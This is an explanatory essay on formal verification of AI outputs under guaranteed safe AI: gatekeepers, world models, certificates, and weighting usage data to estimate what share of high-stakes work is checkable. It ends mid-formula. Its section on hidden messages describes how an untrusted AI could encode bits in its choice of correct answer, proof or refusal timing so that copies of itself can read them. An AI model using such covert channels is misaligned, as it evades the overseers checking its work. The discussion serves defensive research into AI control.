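# How much high-stakes AI work can be formally checked

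## The question and where it came from

Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form a machine can check, that a program or device meets a precise written specification. Alan Turing proved properties of a program as early as 1949, and engineers now apply the method to a small number of critical systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending it to the work of AI systems. A machine would check what a powerful AI produces, and people would act on the output only if it passed. How widely this scheme could apply depends on how much of an AI's work a machine can check.

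A software company might ask an AI system for a routine that encrypts messages, and a minister's office might ask the same system whether to impose sanctions on a neighbouring country and on which goods.

The company can write down what a right answer is. Decrypting an encrypted message with the same key must give back the original, for every message and every key. The output must match a published cipher standard bit for bit, and the routine must never read memory that doesn't belong to it. A statement of this kind, precise enough for a machine to read, is a formal specification. A machine can test the routine against it, and the company need not trust the AI or even know which AI wrote the code. (Passing the test would not make the cipher unbreakable. That depends on the standard, which the company took as given.)

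Nobody can write the equivalent for the sanctions memo. The minister wants advice that will serve the country, and whether it does depends on how a foreign government reacts, which firms find a way round the rules, and what the minister's country should want. A machine could check that the memo's trade figures add up, but it could not check the recommendation.

### Proof and proof checking

Most programmers gain confidence in a program by testing it on many inputs and looking at the results. This covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible input.

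A toy cipher shows the difference. It combines each bit of the message with a bit of the key by an operation called "exclusive or", written ⊕, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. To decrypt, the receiver combines the result with the key again. Does this always return the original message? With messages and keys of 128 bits there are 2^256 combinations, roughly 10^77, so no computer will ever try them all. But for any message m and key k:

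(m ⊕ k) ⊕ k = m ⊕ (k ⊕ k) = m ⊕ 0 = m

Three steps settle every case, and each applies one rule: grouping makes no difference, combining anything with itself gives zeros, and combining anything with zeros leaves it unchanged.

A formal proof is an argument of this sort with nothing left out. Every line is either a starting assumption or follows from earlier lines by a rule from a short fixed list. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line meets this requirement, which it can do without understanding why the argument works. Proofs about real programs are far longer than the toy one and take a lot of specialised labour to find, but checking them is still mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that it is a needle. They say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

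This gap between finding and checking makes proof attractive for dealing with an AI that people do not trust. The AI can search for a proof by any method, including ones that no human understands. If the proof has a hole in it, the checker rejects it, however persuasive the AI is in conversation. A proof that passes serves as a certificate, which is evidence, easier to check than to find, that an output meets its specification. People still have to trust the checker, the machine it runs on, and their own specification.

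### How guaranteed safe AI works

Testing has an obvious weakness when the thing under test is a large AI model, and Dalrymple and colleagues start from it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways round its safety precautions within a day. Testers can miss a failure that an adversary later finds. The paper's seventeen authors, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, therefore want developers of dangerous systems to supply a positive guarantee, much as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have to. (Dalrymple worked at ARIA, a British research funding agency whose own programme in this area later changed course.)

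They call the family of designs that would supply one "guaranteed safe AI". For an AI that schedules the generators on an electricity grid, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. People write a safety specification. It might require that no line ever carries more than its rated load.
2. People build a world model, a formal description of the environment in which the output will act. Here it covers the lines, the generators and the range of demand that customers might place on them.
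3. The AI proposes an output, in this case a schedule for the next day.
4. A verifier checks whether the schedule meets the specification in the world that the model describes. In the simplest case the verifier is just a proof checker, and the AI has to hand over a proof along with the schedule.
5. A gatekeeper, which sits between the AI and the grid, releases the schedule if the check succeeds and blocks it if not.

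Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, described the gatekeeper in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a post in which his co-author Nora Ammann answers objections to the framework. By his account, the AI can do any computation as long as it delivers both a solution and a proof. Ammann largely agrees with critics that this kind of reasoning can't be applied to the insides of large neural networks, but the guarantee covers only the output.

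The guarantee can be a strict proof that a violation never happens, or a proof that its probability stays below some number. Ammann's post gives the example of at most a 1% chance that part of a system exceeds 15°C. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker guarantee, that an estimate of the risk will converge on a correct bound as the computation continues.

Most of the difficulty is in the world model. Without one, a verifier can only relate a program's outputs to its inputs, which is nearly enough for the encryption routine. The paper's world model for a similar task, translating code between programming languages, is little more than limits on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. A specification about consequences, such as "no one comes to harm", needs a model of how outputs lead to them.

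Such a model can never be complete, but Ammann argues that it only has to be sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. A model can be made sound by limiting what it claims. For example, it can include the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without a prediction of the exact temperature. If the schedule is safe at every temperature below 50, no exact prediction is needed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human beings the same way, by including a set of possible behaviours in the model and requiring the output to be safe under all of them.

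However, we can't prove anything with a model that permits every behaviour. For a slow robot that must not run into people, the set of behaviours can stay small because people only walk so fast. For the sanctions, the model would have to include every response open to the foreign government, including war, so hardly any recommendation would pass, and doing nothing would probably fail too.

The paper also gives a simple formula for cases where the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, and the AI's plan provably meets the specification for n steps when the model is right, then the plan meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Because the guarantee weakens over time, the paper suggests deploying a system for a limited period, after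 which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new check succeeds. It also suggests using monitors to compare incoming data with the model's predictions and hand control to a trusted backup when the two diverge.

### The request for an estimate

The question of how much work fits this scheme came up in the discussion of Ammann's post, prompted by a passage about psychology. Ammann intends guaranteed safe AI for systems that may no longer be safe to talk to, because they might model and exploit the minds of people who read their output. Proving an answer correct does not remove that danger, because when many answers are correct, an AI could choose among them to encode a hidden message, a technique called steganography. Ammann's remedy is to also require proof that the correct answer is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of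 information.

This condition is so strict that even the encryption routine would fail it, unless the specification also fixed the text of the program. Programmers can write the same cipher in many ways. Ammann allows for a looser version, which limits how much information the choice among correct answers can carry.

One commenter doubted that any of this would deal with manipulation. The commenter claimed to be generally a fan of formal verification and to have done part of a PhD in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications. (This was apparently Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He started out in program synthesis, according to his biography at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he did part of his doctorate.) The commenter suggested that the proposal might amount to not building such AIs, in which case its advocates should say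 so, or to using them only for tasks where people can formally verify soundness and uniqueness. In the second case, the commenter wanted "an estimate of what fraction of economically valuable work this corresponds to".

The discussion produced no estimate of that fraction. Someone instead suggested bounding the psychological danger by assuming that people can withstand manipulation by messages below a certain number of bits, and rationing their use of the AI to match. They conceded that nobody knows a good value for that number, and that the timing of the AI's answers could leak further information.

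Ammann's post roughly sorts domains by how well the approach fits them. Ammann writes that it fits best where people have a solid scientific understanding of the domain and chaotic dynamics do not dominate, as in electrical grids, supply chains and R&D processes. Chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Problems that depend on what individual people do are also a poor fit, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their differences. For example, a grid operator can predict the evening demand of a million households without knowing any of them, while the effect of sanctions may depend on the mood of one head of government.

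Ammann's answer to the commenter is incomplete. Ammann says that a lot of socially and economically valuable domains, more than one might think, have the scientific understanding needed, and that many narrow applications could together reach quite widely. But "a lot" could mean a tenth or a half, and a single domain can contain very different tasks. "R&D processes" includes running a chemical reactor within safe limits, which resembles the grid, and deciding which line of research to pursue, which resembles the sanctions.

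Other participants in the debate have taken positions that imply very different fractions. Omohundro's position implies that nearly all high-stakes AI work can be formally checked. He argues that any problem humans want solved can be solved just as well by an AI that accepts only formal problem specifications and returns solutions with proofs. If that is true, a society could put every powerful AI behind a gatekeeper and give up almost nothing. The sanctions request is a clear difficulty for this claim, because the minister has no formal specification, and an AI that accepts only formal specifications can't help to find out what the minister wants.

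Max Tegmark, a physicist who also co-wrote the framework, proposes in his talk *Provably Safe AI* to use the most powerful neural networks to learn new algorithms and knowledge, extract these into formally verified software, and deploy only the software. He conjectures that the extractable fraction of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence. That may well be right, but it doesn't mean the checkable fraction grows at the same rate. If knowledge about foreign governments were turned into tidy code, there would still be no specification against which to prove that the code gives good advice.

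Zac Hatfield-Dodds, of the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a safety specification and a world model don't solve the problem, because somebody must still show that the model matches the real world. His comment under Ammann's post goes further and calls it risible to claim that people will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. He also accuses the advocates of being inconsistent about the method's scope. When they discuss feasibility, he says, they limit it to closed, well-understood domains and leave out natural language, but when they discuss importance, they say the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI in general.

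Whether that accusation is fair depends largely on how much of the work in which a failure would be catastrophic falls in closed domains. If most of it does, the advocates can hold both positions without contradiction, but if very little does, a guarantee for those domains leaves most of the danger in place. A commenter on *provably safe ai worldview and projects*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, made a milder form of the complaint, saying that proving a prediction market runs as designed is feasible but does nothing about AI-created bioweapons.

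The number is as useful to supporters as it is to sceptics. Ammann defends guaranteed safe AI as one part of a portfolio of safety research, and deciding how much to invest in each part requires some idea of what it could cover. A government considering a rule that powerful AI may act only through a gatekeeper would want to know how much work can't be formally checked, because people would have to forgo that work, do it themselves or accept it without proof. Economic value, the commenter's unit, may be the wrong measure for that purpose, because encryption code earns a tiny part of national income but a flaw in it can expose everybody's messages.

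## What makes an output formally checkable

Counting the outputs that a machine can check requires a rule for which ones qualify. The rule has to hold even if the AI is trying to get a bad output through. A suitable rule comes from computer science research on programs that justify their own answers, which McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010).

Their opening example is about networks, but the same problem arises in seating a dinner party. A host has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who dislike each other, and wants to know whether any seating keeps every such pair apart. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, so the host can't tell whether the answer is right. A certifying program also returns evidence. If the answer is yes, the evidence is a seating plan, and the host can check that no pair on the list shares a table. If the answer is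 no, the evidence is a ring of guests, odd in number, in which each dislikes the next and the last dislikes the first. Neighbours in the ring have to sit at different tables, so the tables must alternate around it. With an odd number of guests, that puts the last at the same table as the first, so no seating can work.

The host doesn't have to know how the program found the ring, or that every impossible guest list contains one.

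### The definition

Write a for the output (the artifact), c for the certificate and φ for the formal specification. A checker C reads all three and accepts or rejects. It is sound if, for every a and every c,

C(a, c, φ) = accept ⟹ a satisfies φ

An output is formally checkable when people have a specification and a sound checker for it, and the AI can supply a certificate that the checker accepts in a reasonable time. A checker is sound if every output it accepts meets the specification, even when a hostile AI designed the output and certificate to fool it.

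A rejected output may still be good, because the fault may lie only in its certificate. A checker is complete if every good output has some certificate that it accepts. A sound but incomplete checker rejects some good outputs whatever certificate they come with, but it never accepts a bad one.

The certificate can also be a conversation. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student whose language model answers an algebra question with "42". The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that average gives no assurance about this question. They propose a fixed verifier program that questions the model and then accepts or rejects its answer. The chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is at most s, whichever model it questions and however much computing power that model has. If the verifier accepts a fraction β of a model's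 answers, the model must be right on at least β − s of the questions, so 95% acceptance with s at 1% implies that at least 94% are correct. The guarantee on single questions is more useful to the student, because with s at 1% the verifier rejects any particular wrong answer with probability at least 99%.

### What acceptance leaves open

An accepted output meets its specification, but the specification may not capture what anyone wanted. The 2025 paper *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* explains that no computation can close this specification gap, because a user's intent exists only in the user's head and is expressed only in ordinary language, which has no formal meaning. A machine that can check a program against a specification therefore has nothing to check the specification against. If the specification leaves something out, the user's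 description probably does too.

People can narrow the gap by looking at what different readings of a request would produce. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, suggests small tests that separate the likely readings. A user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from a list could see from a sample result that the program keeps the oldest entry, when they wanted the newest.

If the specification concerns effects in the world, there is also a model gap, the difference between the world model and the real environment. The checker and the machine that runs it can contain errors too. McConnell and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, proving a program correct means verifying the processor, the operating system and the compiler as well. Checkers are at least small, which makes them easier to verify. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes proving checkers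 correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs.

But Isabelle/HOL is software too, so someone could ask for a proof that it is correct. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) discusses this regress. Having a verifier certify itself does not solve the problem, because an error could make it wrongly confirm its own correctness. At some point people accept a verifier without proof, as mathematicians accept an axiom. Hardware adds another risk. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. One known attack repeatedly reads the same row of memory until bits flip in an adjacent row.

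The specification gap is probably the hardest of these to shrink. Engineers can run two independently written checkers on different machines, but a second specification by the same person will share that person's misunderstandings.

### Degrees of checkability

People use "verified" for anything from a mathematical proof to a manager's signature. The possibilities form a rough order, strongest first:

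1. Proof of a full functional specification, which fixes all the behaviour users care about.
2. Proof of one property, for example that a program never reads memory that doesn't belong to it. The program may still compute the wrong thing.
3. Proof relative to a world model, as with the electricity schedule that never overloads a line.
4. Passing tests or simulations.
5. Expert review.
6. Judgment by later results, as with an investment tip.
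7. No agreed standard, where people would go on disagreeing even after seeing the results.

The definition covers only the first three degrees. A single scale hides some differences, and Dalrymple and colleagues use separate scales for specifications, world models and verifiers. On their scale for world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks one step above having no model, and a proof about such a simulator is worth little more than a simulation. The third degree is worth much only if experts have audited the model or derived it from physical laws.

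The line is also stricter than theirs on risk estimates that become correct as the computation continues. They accept some of these estimates. Here, such an estimate counts as a test until it comes with a bound on its remaining error, because without that bound nobody knows how far off it is.

What would change if tests counted? Most software would qualify, because programmers can run it and look at the results, and any estimate of the checkable share would jump. For ordinary bugs that might be fair. It is much less fair for an AI that hides a fault on purpose. A routine that takes a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so if a single secret number triggers the fault, a million random tests have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of hitting it. (When the inputs are few enough to try them all, testing amounts to proof. A routine that takes one byte has only 256.)

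If expert review counted as formal checking, even the sanctions memo would qualify. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which studies people who review a model's answers, notes that the classical theory of interactive proofs assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, while human reviewers make mistakes. An AI could learn which mistakes a given reviewer tends to make. If expert review were included, the share of work counted as formally checkable would mostly measure how much work people are willing to approve.

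### Five outputs put to the test

A sorting routine reaches the top degree. The specification requires the output to contain exactly the items of the input, a requirement people tend to forget, and to list them in ascending order. A machine can check a proof that the routine meets this specification for every list.

Whether a chess move can be formally checked depends on what the AI claims about it. Suppose the AI claims that its move forces checkmate in three, and each side has about 30 possible moves per turn. The certificate lists an answer to each of the opponent's replies, so the checker plays through 30 × 30 = 900 lines. Without a certificate, the checker would also have to try the AI's possible later moves, which makes 30^4, or 810,000, lines. If the AI instead claims, early in a game, to have found the best move, the specification is just as precise. But a certificate would have to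 cover so many lines that nobody can produce one, so the claim can't be checked in practice.

A bridge design can reach the third degree in principle. The proof would show that no beam exceeds its rated stress under any load and wind speed up to stated limits, given a model of the steel and the ground. Engineers usually use simulations and safety margins instead, and these work well. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. So an output can fall below the line and still be very safe, at least when nobody is deliberately searching for a load that the simulation left out.

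When a contract is translated from English into German, a machine can check that every sum, date and name is carried over, but not that both texts impose the same duties, because nobody has formally defined what legal German means. A bilingual lawyer has to check that. If the contract were a program that makes payments automatically, a translation into another programming language could be formally checked in full.

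A machine can check that the withdrawal dates in a ceasefire proposal are in order and that the two armies' zones don't overlap on the map. Whether the shooting stops depends on the commanders, so it can only be checked afterwards, and the parties may never agree on whether the terms were worth accepting. When diplomats speak of "verifying" a ceasefire, they mean watching whether the other side keeps to it. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes checking a system that you control from checking one that somebody else controls. Satellite pictures of departing tanks are evidence about the other side's conduct, but they don't show in advance that the proposal was good.

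Each of the five has some part that a machine can check. Counting the whole contract as checkable because a machine can check its dates would make an estimate far too high.

### Verifier's law

In AI research, "verifiable" often has a looser meaning. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), writes about tasks that are much easier to verify than to do. A layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, although building it took engineers years. But an afternoon of clicking around is only a test. Wei also gives an example with no such advantage, the sum of two 900-digit numbers, which takes as much work to check as to compute. A machine can still check that sum perfectly by adding the numbers again. A task can therefore be easy to verify without being formally checkable, and the reverse. (If the checker has to redo all the work, though, people hardly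 need the AI.)

Wei's law is that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and a computer can score many solutions at once, within seconds, with little noise and on a graded scale. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes much the same claim. His conditions, quoted in Willison (2025), are that the AI can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward.

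A training reward only has to be right on average, but a check that decides whether to accept an output has to be right about that output. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes tasks whose solutions can be checked directly from tasks that need privileged information, such as the known answers to competition mathematics problems. Answer keys work in training, but new problems don't come with them. A formal proof of a famous open conjecture would be easy to check, but rewarding a model only for finding one would work poorly in training, because a model that never finds the proof always scores zero. Amit and colleagues combine checking and training by using their verifier's verdicts as the reward.

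If the law holds, AI will improve fastest on work that is easy to score, and the checkable share of AI work may become larger than the checkable share of human work. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people proposed. This is weak evidence that AI improves faster on easy-to-score work than on other work because, as Wei says, benchmarks that are hard to score are less likely to become popular, and we can learn little from the popular ones about how AI does on the rest. Keles, whose blog Wei recommends, adds that people still choose what to check, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system.

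Being measurable is also different from being formally checkable. Overcoming Bias' *What Info Is Verifiable?* explains that economists call information verifiable when it can be the basis of a contract or a court decision. For example, people can insure against rain tomorrow but not against feeling discouraged. Rain is easy to measure once it has fallen, but a gatekeeper has to decide before the outcome can be measured. Measurements can also poorly reflect what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. An AI that drafts ceasefires to minimise reported violations might do best by making violations hard to report.

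### Is checking easier than producing?

Some writers on AI safety dispute the general idea that verifying is easier than generating. One clear counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. NP, the class of problems people often cite to support the idea, includes only problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, but that is no evidence about problems outside NP.

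The usual reply is that a customer doesn't have to accept every possible program, and can return a confusing one and ask for a program with a proof that it stops, which is easy to check. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is quick, but no one knows how to tell whether a given large number is such a product without factoring it. The check is easy if the sender also provides the two primes. The definition already requires a certificate, so these counterexamples don't refute it.

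The sceptics' case is stronger for claims that something is absent. It is usually easy to confirm a security flaw that somebody has pointed out, but hard to confirm that there are none. One AI could search another's work for flaws and people could fix each one it finds, but the search may still miss some. A formal proof can rule out flaws, but only of kinds that people have defined.

### Hidden messages in correct answers

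The more correct answers a task has, the more information an AI can hide in its choice among them. Suppose a program contains ten pairs of instructions, and the order within each pair makes no difference. The AI can write the program in 2^10 = 1,024 correct ways. If it puts a pair in alphabetical order for a 0 and in reverse order for a 1, it can send ten bits to anyone who knows the scheme, such as another copy of itself. A hundred such programs could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a sentence or two. The checker accepts all of them because they are correct.

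An AI that can choose freely among k acceptable answers can convey up to log₂ k bits through its choice, or log₂(k + 1) if it may also refuse to answer. The uniqueness requirement, a proof that no other answer is acceptable, sets k to 1 and leaves only the choice between answering and refusing, which is one bit. People must also never see the certificate, because one answer can have many proofs and the AI could encode a message in its choice of proof. Even with both restrictions, the AI could convey up to 1,000 bits over a thousand requests by choosing when to refuse.

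The looser remedy limits the entropy of the AI's choice, meaning its information content in bits. If the AI picks answer i with probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is zero if the AI always picks the same answer and log₂ k if it is equally likely to pick any of k answers. Nobody knows these probabilities for an AI they don't trust, so it is safest to assume the maximum entropy and limit the number of acceptable answers, which means at most eight answers for a limit of three bits.

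Both remedies rule out a lot of useful work. Sums and yes-or-no questions have one right answer, but schedules, designs and most programs have many. People can add rules until only one answer remains, such as by asking for the cheapest electricity schedule and breaking ties alphabetically. The AI then has to prove that no cheaper schedule exists, which is usually much harder than proving that no power line overloads. A schedule within 1% of the lowest cost would fail the check, even though the grid operator would happily use it.

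Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, studied the mathematical version of this requirement. In their setting each problem has one designated answer. A dishonest prover can cause the verifier to output nothing, but has only a small chance of getting it to output a different answer. They show that a short exchange is enough for the problem of matching up two copies of a network with different labels, even when several matchings work. They also show that a short exchange is unlikely to be enough for NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, which include many practical scheduling problems. If it were enough, a widely held belief about how computational problems rank in difficulty would be false. The prospects are better for problems that computers can already solve fairly fast. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives methods for some of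 these, in which checking that an answer is the designated one takes much less work than finding it.

Removing the choice after the check sometimes takes less work. A small trusted program could erase the ten bits by putting each of the ten pairs of instructions in alphabetical order. It would not remove a message hidden in the choice between two different algorithms, because no program can reduce all equivalent programs to one standard form.

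## What the share is a share of

A machine can check the whole of a sorting routine, but in a translated contract it can check only the sums, dates and names. To get one number for all AI work, someone has to decide how much each piece of work counts. The coverage share is therefore a weighted average:

coverage share = Σ(weight × checkable fraction) / Σ(weight)

The checkable fraction of a use is the part that could pass a formal check. It is 1 for the sorting routine and 0 for the recommendation in the sanctions memo. Suppose the routine has a weight of 3 and the contract, which is one-fifth checkable, has a weight of 1. The coverage share is then (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 80%. With the weights swapped, it is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 40%, although neither output has changed.

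The checkable fraction also depends on what the weights measure. In a translated contract, the checkable parts might be the sums, dates and names. If these make up 5% of the text but errors in them cause 30% of the losses from bad translations, the contract is 5% checkable by text and 30% checkable by losses.

### High-stakes uses

Both sums in the formula include only high-stakes uses, which are those whose failure or misuse could cause large or irreversible harm, or could shape how people develop and control powerful AI. The sums exclude a request for a recipe but include a change to the code that an AI laboratory uses to train its next model, even if a mistake in that code would hurt nobody right away.

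The test for high-stakes work is based on consequences, so it can include some outputs of a given type and exclude others. For example, it includes code for a hospital's infusion pumps but not code for a card game.

Small harms that add up are harder to classify. If a chatbot gives ten million people slightly wrong advice about a common medicine, the conversations are high-stakes only when taken together. It makes more sense to judge them together, because the same model produces every answer and can repeat a mistake across them.

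### Five weightings

A hypothetical firm has 100 sessions with an AI in a month. Fifteen of them produce code, and these use 60% of the tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies use to measure what a model reads and writes. The code affects £5m of business through a new payments page. The other 85 sessions affect £100m, mostly through memos about buying a competitor. Programmers would have charged £3,000 for the code, and other staff £7,000 for the rest. The code has a 2% chance of exposing customers' records, which would cost the firm £20m, and the memos have a 1% chance of leading to a £10m loss.

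| Weight | Code | Everything else | Code's share | Coverage share if a machine can check half the code and nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 15 | 85 | 15% | 7.5% |
| Tokens | 60% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Wages | £3,000 | £7,000 | 30% | 15% |
| Value of decisions affected | £5m | £100m | about 5% | about 2.4% |
| Expected harm | £400,000 | £100,000 | 80% | 40% |

Someone who wanted to make formal checking look useless could truthfully quote 2.4%, and an enthusiast could quote 40%. (These figures cover all 100 sessions. If only three of the code sessions and seven of the others are high-stakes, code makes up 30% of the sessions that count.)

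Conversations are the easiest unit to count, but counting them gives a question about a film the same weight as a question about a reactor. The count also depends on how the software divides the work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many smaller requests, so a count of requests records one job several times.

Token counts measure how much work the machine does. This is useful for planning data centres, but a one-line answer about a drug dose can matter more than a thousand lines of code for a game.

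Wages, or revenue from the work, come closest to the economic value that the commenter under Ammann's post asked about. But they only measure the value of the labour the AI replaces, and on the payments page, £3,000 of programming could lose the firm £20m.

Weighting by the value of the decisions affected comes closer to measuring what is at stake, but it is easy to count the same value twice. If twenty memos to a board bear on the same £80m purchase and each gets the full amount as its weight, the total is £1.6bn. The £80m has to be divided among the memos according to how much each one influenced the board, and a memo the board ignored should get nothing. Usage logs don't show how much each memo influenced the board, because the transcript ends before the board meets.

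Expected harm is the chance that an output would fail if it were not formally checked, multiplied by the damage if it did. If the chance were measured after checking, a routine with a proof would have almost no expected harm and so almost no weight, and the coverage share would fall as checking improved. With the unchecked chance, the coverage share is the fraction of expected harm that formal checks could remove, provided the specifications and world models are right.

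This is probably the best weighting for a government considering a gatekeeper rule, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Past failure rates help predict accidents, but they are a poor guide to an AI that hides faults on purpose, because it could put them where they would do the most damage.

### What people use Claude for

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its AI model Claude. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used a classifier to sort conversations into more than 30 categories by their main output. The conversations came from ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common output at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work, such as apps and scripts, made up about a sixth.

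Most of the rest was prose. About a third of conversations produced conversational outputs like explanations and guidance, and another third produced written products like documents and presentations. Much of this was not high-stakes under any reasonable threshold, since personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. In work conversations, documents and reports were the most common output at 20%, compared with 9% for explanations and 7% for draft emails.

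Coding looked twice as common three months earlier. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), reported that computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 35% of conversations on the Claude.ai website.

Part of the difference may come from the labels. The March edition matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what workers do in each occupation, while the June edition classified what the conversation produced. If a programmer asks why a program crashes and Claude explains the cause, the task is programming but the output is an explanation. If the mix of conversations was the same in both editions and all the code came from computer and mathematical tasks, then about half of the conversations on those tasks produced something other than code.

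The samples differ too. The March figure comes from one week in February. The June edition covers the spring and adds Cowork, but its count of outputs excludes Claude Code, and programmers had been moving their work there from the website. New users were also asking more casual questions. Separating these causes would require applying both kinds of label to the same conversations.

Coding is more common in the API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Economic primitives*, the January edition, that computer and mathematical tasks were 46% of API records in November 2025, against 34% of conversations on the website. Correcting errors in software alone accounted for one in ten API records. By February, Claude Code made up a large part of the API sample, and coding's share of it had grown further, though Claude Code splits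 jobs, which inflates this count. So even by simple counting, code can be a sixth of use or nearly half, depending on the product and the label.

Code's share is larger when measured by tokens instead of conversations. Among work conversations in the June edition, those that built apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median, so building an app used at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation. If every code conversation used three times as many tokens as every other conversation, the sixth of conversations that involve code would use three-eighths of the tokens, even without counting Claude Code.

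But token counts are a poor measure of stakes. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and their mistakes can kill people, yet conversations on pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as those on statistical assistants' tasks.

A high token share for code doesn't mean a machine can check most of those tokens. Anthropic also rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations were among the highest. Types of output with higher autonomy ratings tended to use more tokens (correlation 0.68). Weighting by tokens therefore favours outputs that leave the AI many choices, which are harder for people to specify in full.

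Two measures of the value of AI tasks have moved in opposite directions. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the average US wage for the kind of work done on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, partly because coding moved to the API and simple factual questions became more common. In a separate study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in the seven months to April 2026. Code's share could therefore be falling on the website while it rises in the economy as a whole.

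### Important work that rarely appears in the logs

In the June edition, managers made up 23% of survey respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic says this is probably because managers use Claude for things other than managing. Many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks.

Something similar happens in science. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions, although the scientists surveyed said coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

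People seem to give AI the parts of their work that it already does well. If they also start to delegate decisions, work like the sanctions memo will carry more weight, and a coverage share based on today's logs will be too high.

Economists who study which jobs AI could affect also have to choose weights. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used seven AI models to rate whether AI could halve the time a task takes, for each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Tasks that AI could speed up this much only with extra software or image recognition get partial credit. The most widely used earlier index gives them half credit. The version that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match actual Claude use gives a lower count of exposed workers than that index with half credit, but a higher count with no credit. They conclude that no data can settle how much credit is right,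 and that anyone who publishes such an index should also report the result under other settings. An estimate of the coverage share should likewise be reported under different weights, because the choice between weighting by wages and by expected harm depends on what the estimate is for.

### Producing work and judging it

Unlike usage logs, lists of what people do at work don't depend on who subscribes to Claude. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, used a language model to score all 19,265 task statements in O*NET from 0 to 100. Tasks that involve producing something, such as writing code, drafting a report or carrying out a procedure, score high and count as execution. Tasks that involve judging whether something is correct and fit for use score low and count as evaluation. The average execution share is 68% across all occupations and 62% across white-collar ones.

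Gan tested the scores on a random sample of 200 tasks. Four people rated each task without seeing the model's scores or one another's. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of the four, where 1 would be a perfect match. The people agreed much less with each other. Two of them typically differed by about 24 points on the same task, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.52. Gan also checked how well each person's ratings predicted the average of the other three, and the model's scores predicted it better in all four cases. The scores are therefore a good substitute for a panel's average opinion, but many individual tasks have no agreed answer to match.

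The 62% cannot stand in for the checkable share, because execution and evaluation both contain checkable and uncheckable work. Writing a sorting routine and drafting the sanctions memo are both execution. Comparing a form with fixed rules and approving a strategy are both evaluation, although a machine might do the first perfectly. The averages are also not weighted by stakes. Gan gives an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones, so shutting down a reactor in an emergency would count no more than any other core task.

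Gan's theoretical model does contain a quantity close to the checkable fraction. It is m, the share of checking that machines can do at any scale. People have to check the rest. If they have a total capacity V, each output takes κ units of it, and the AI produces G outputs, then

share checked = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}

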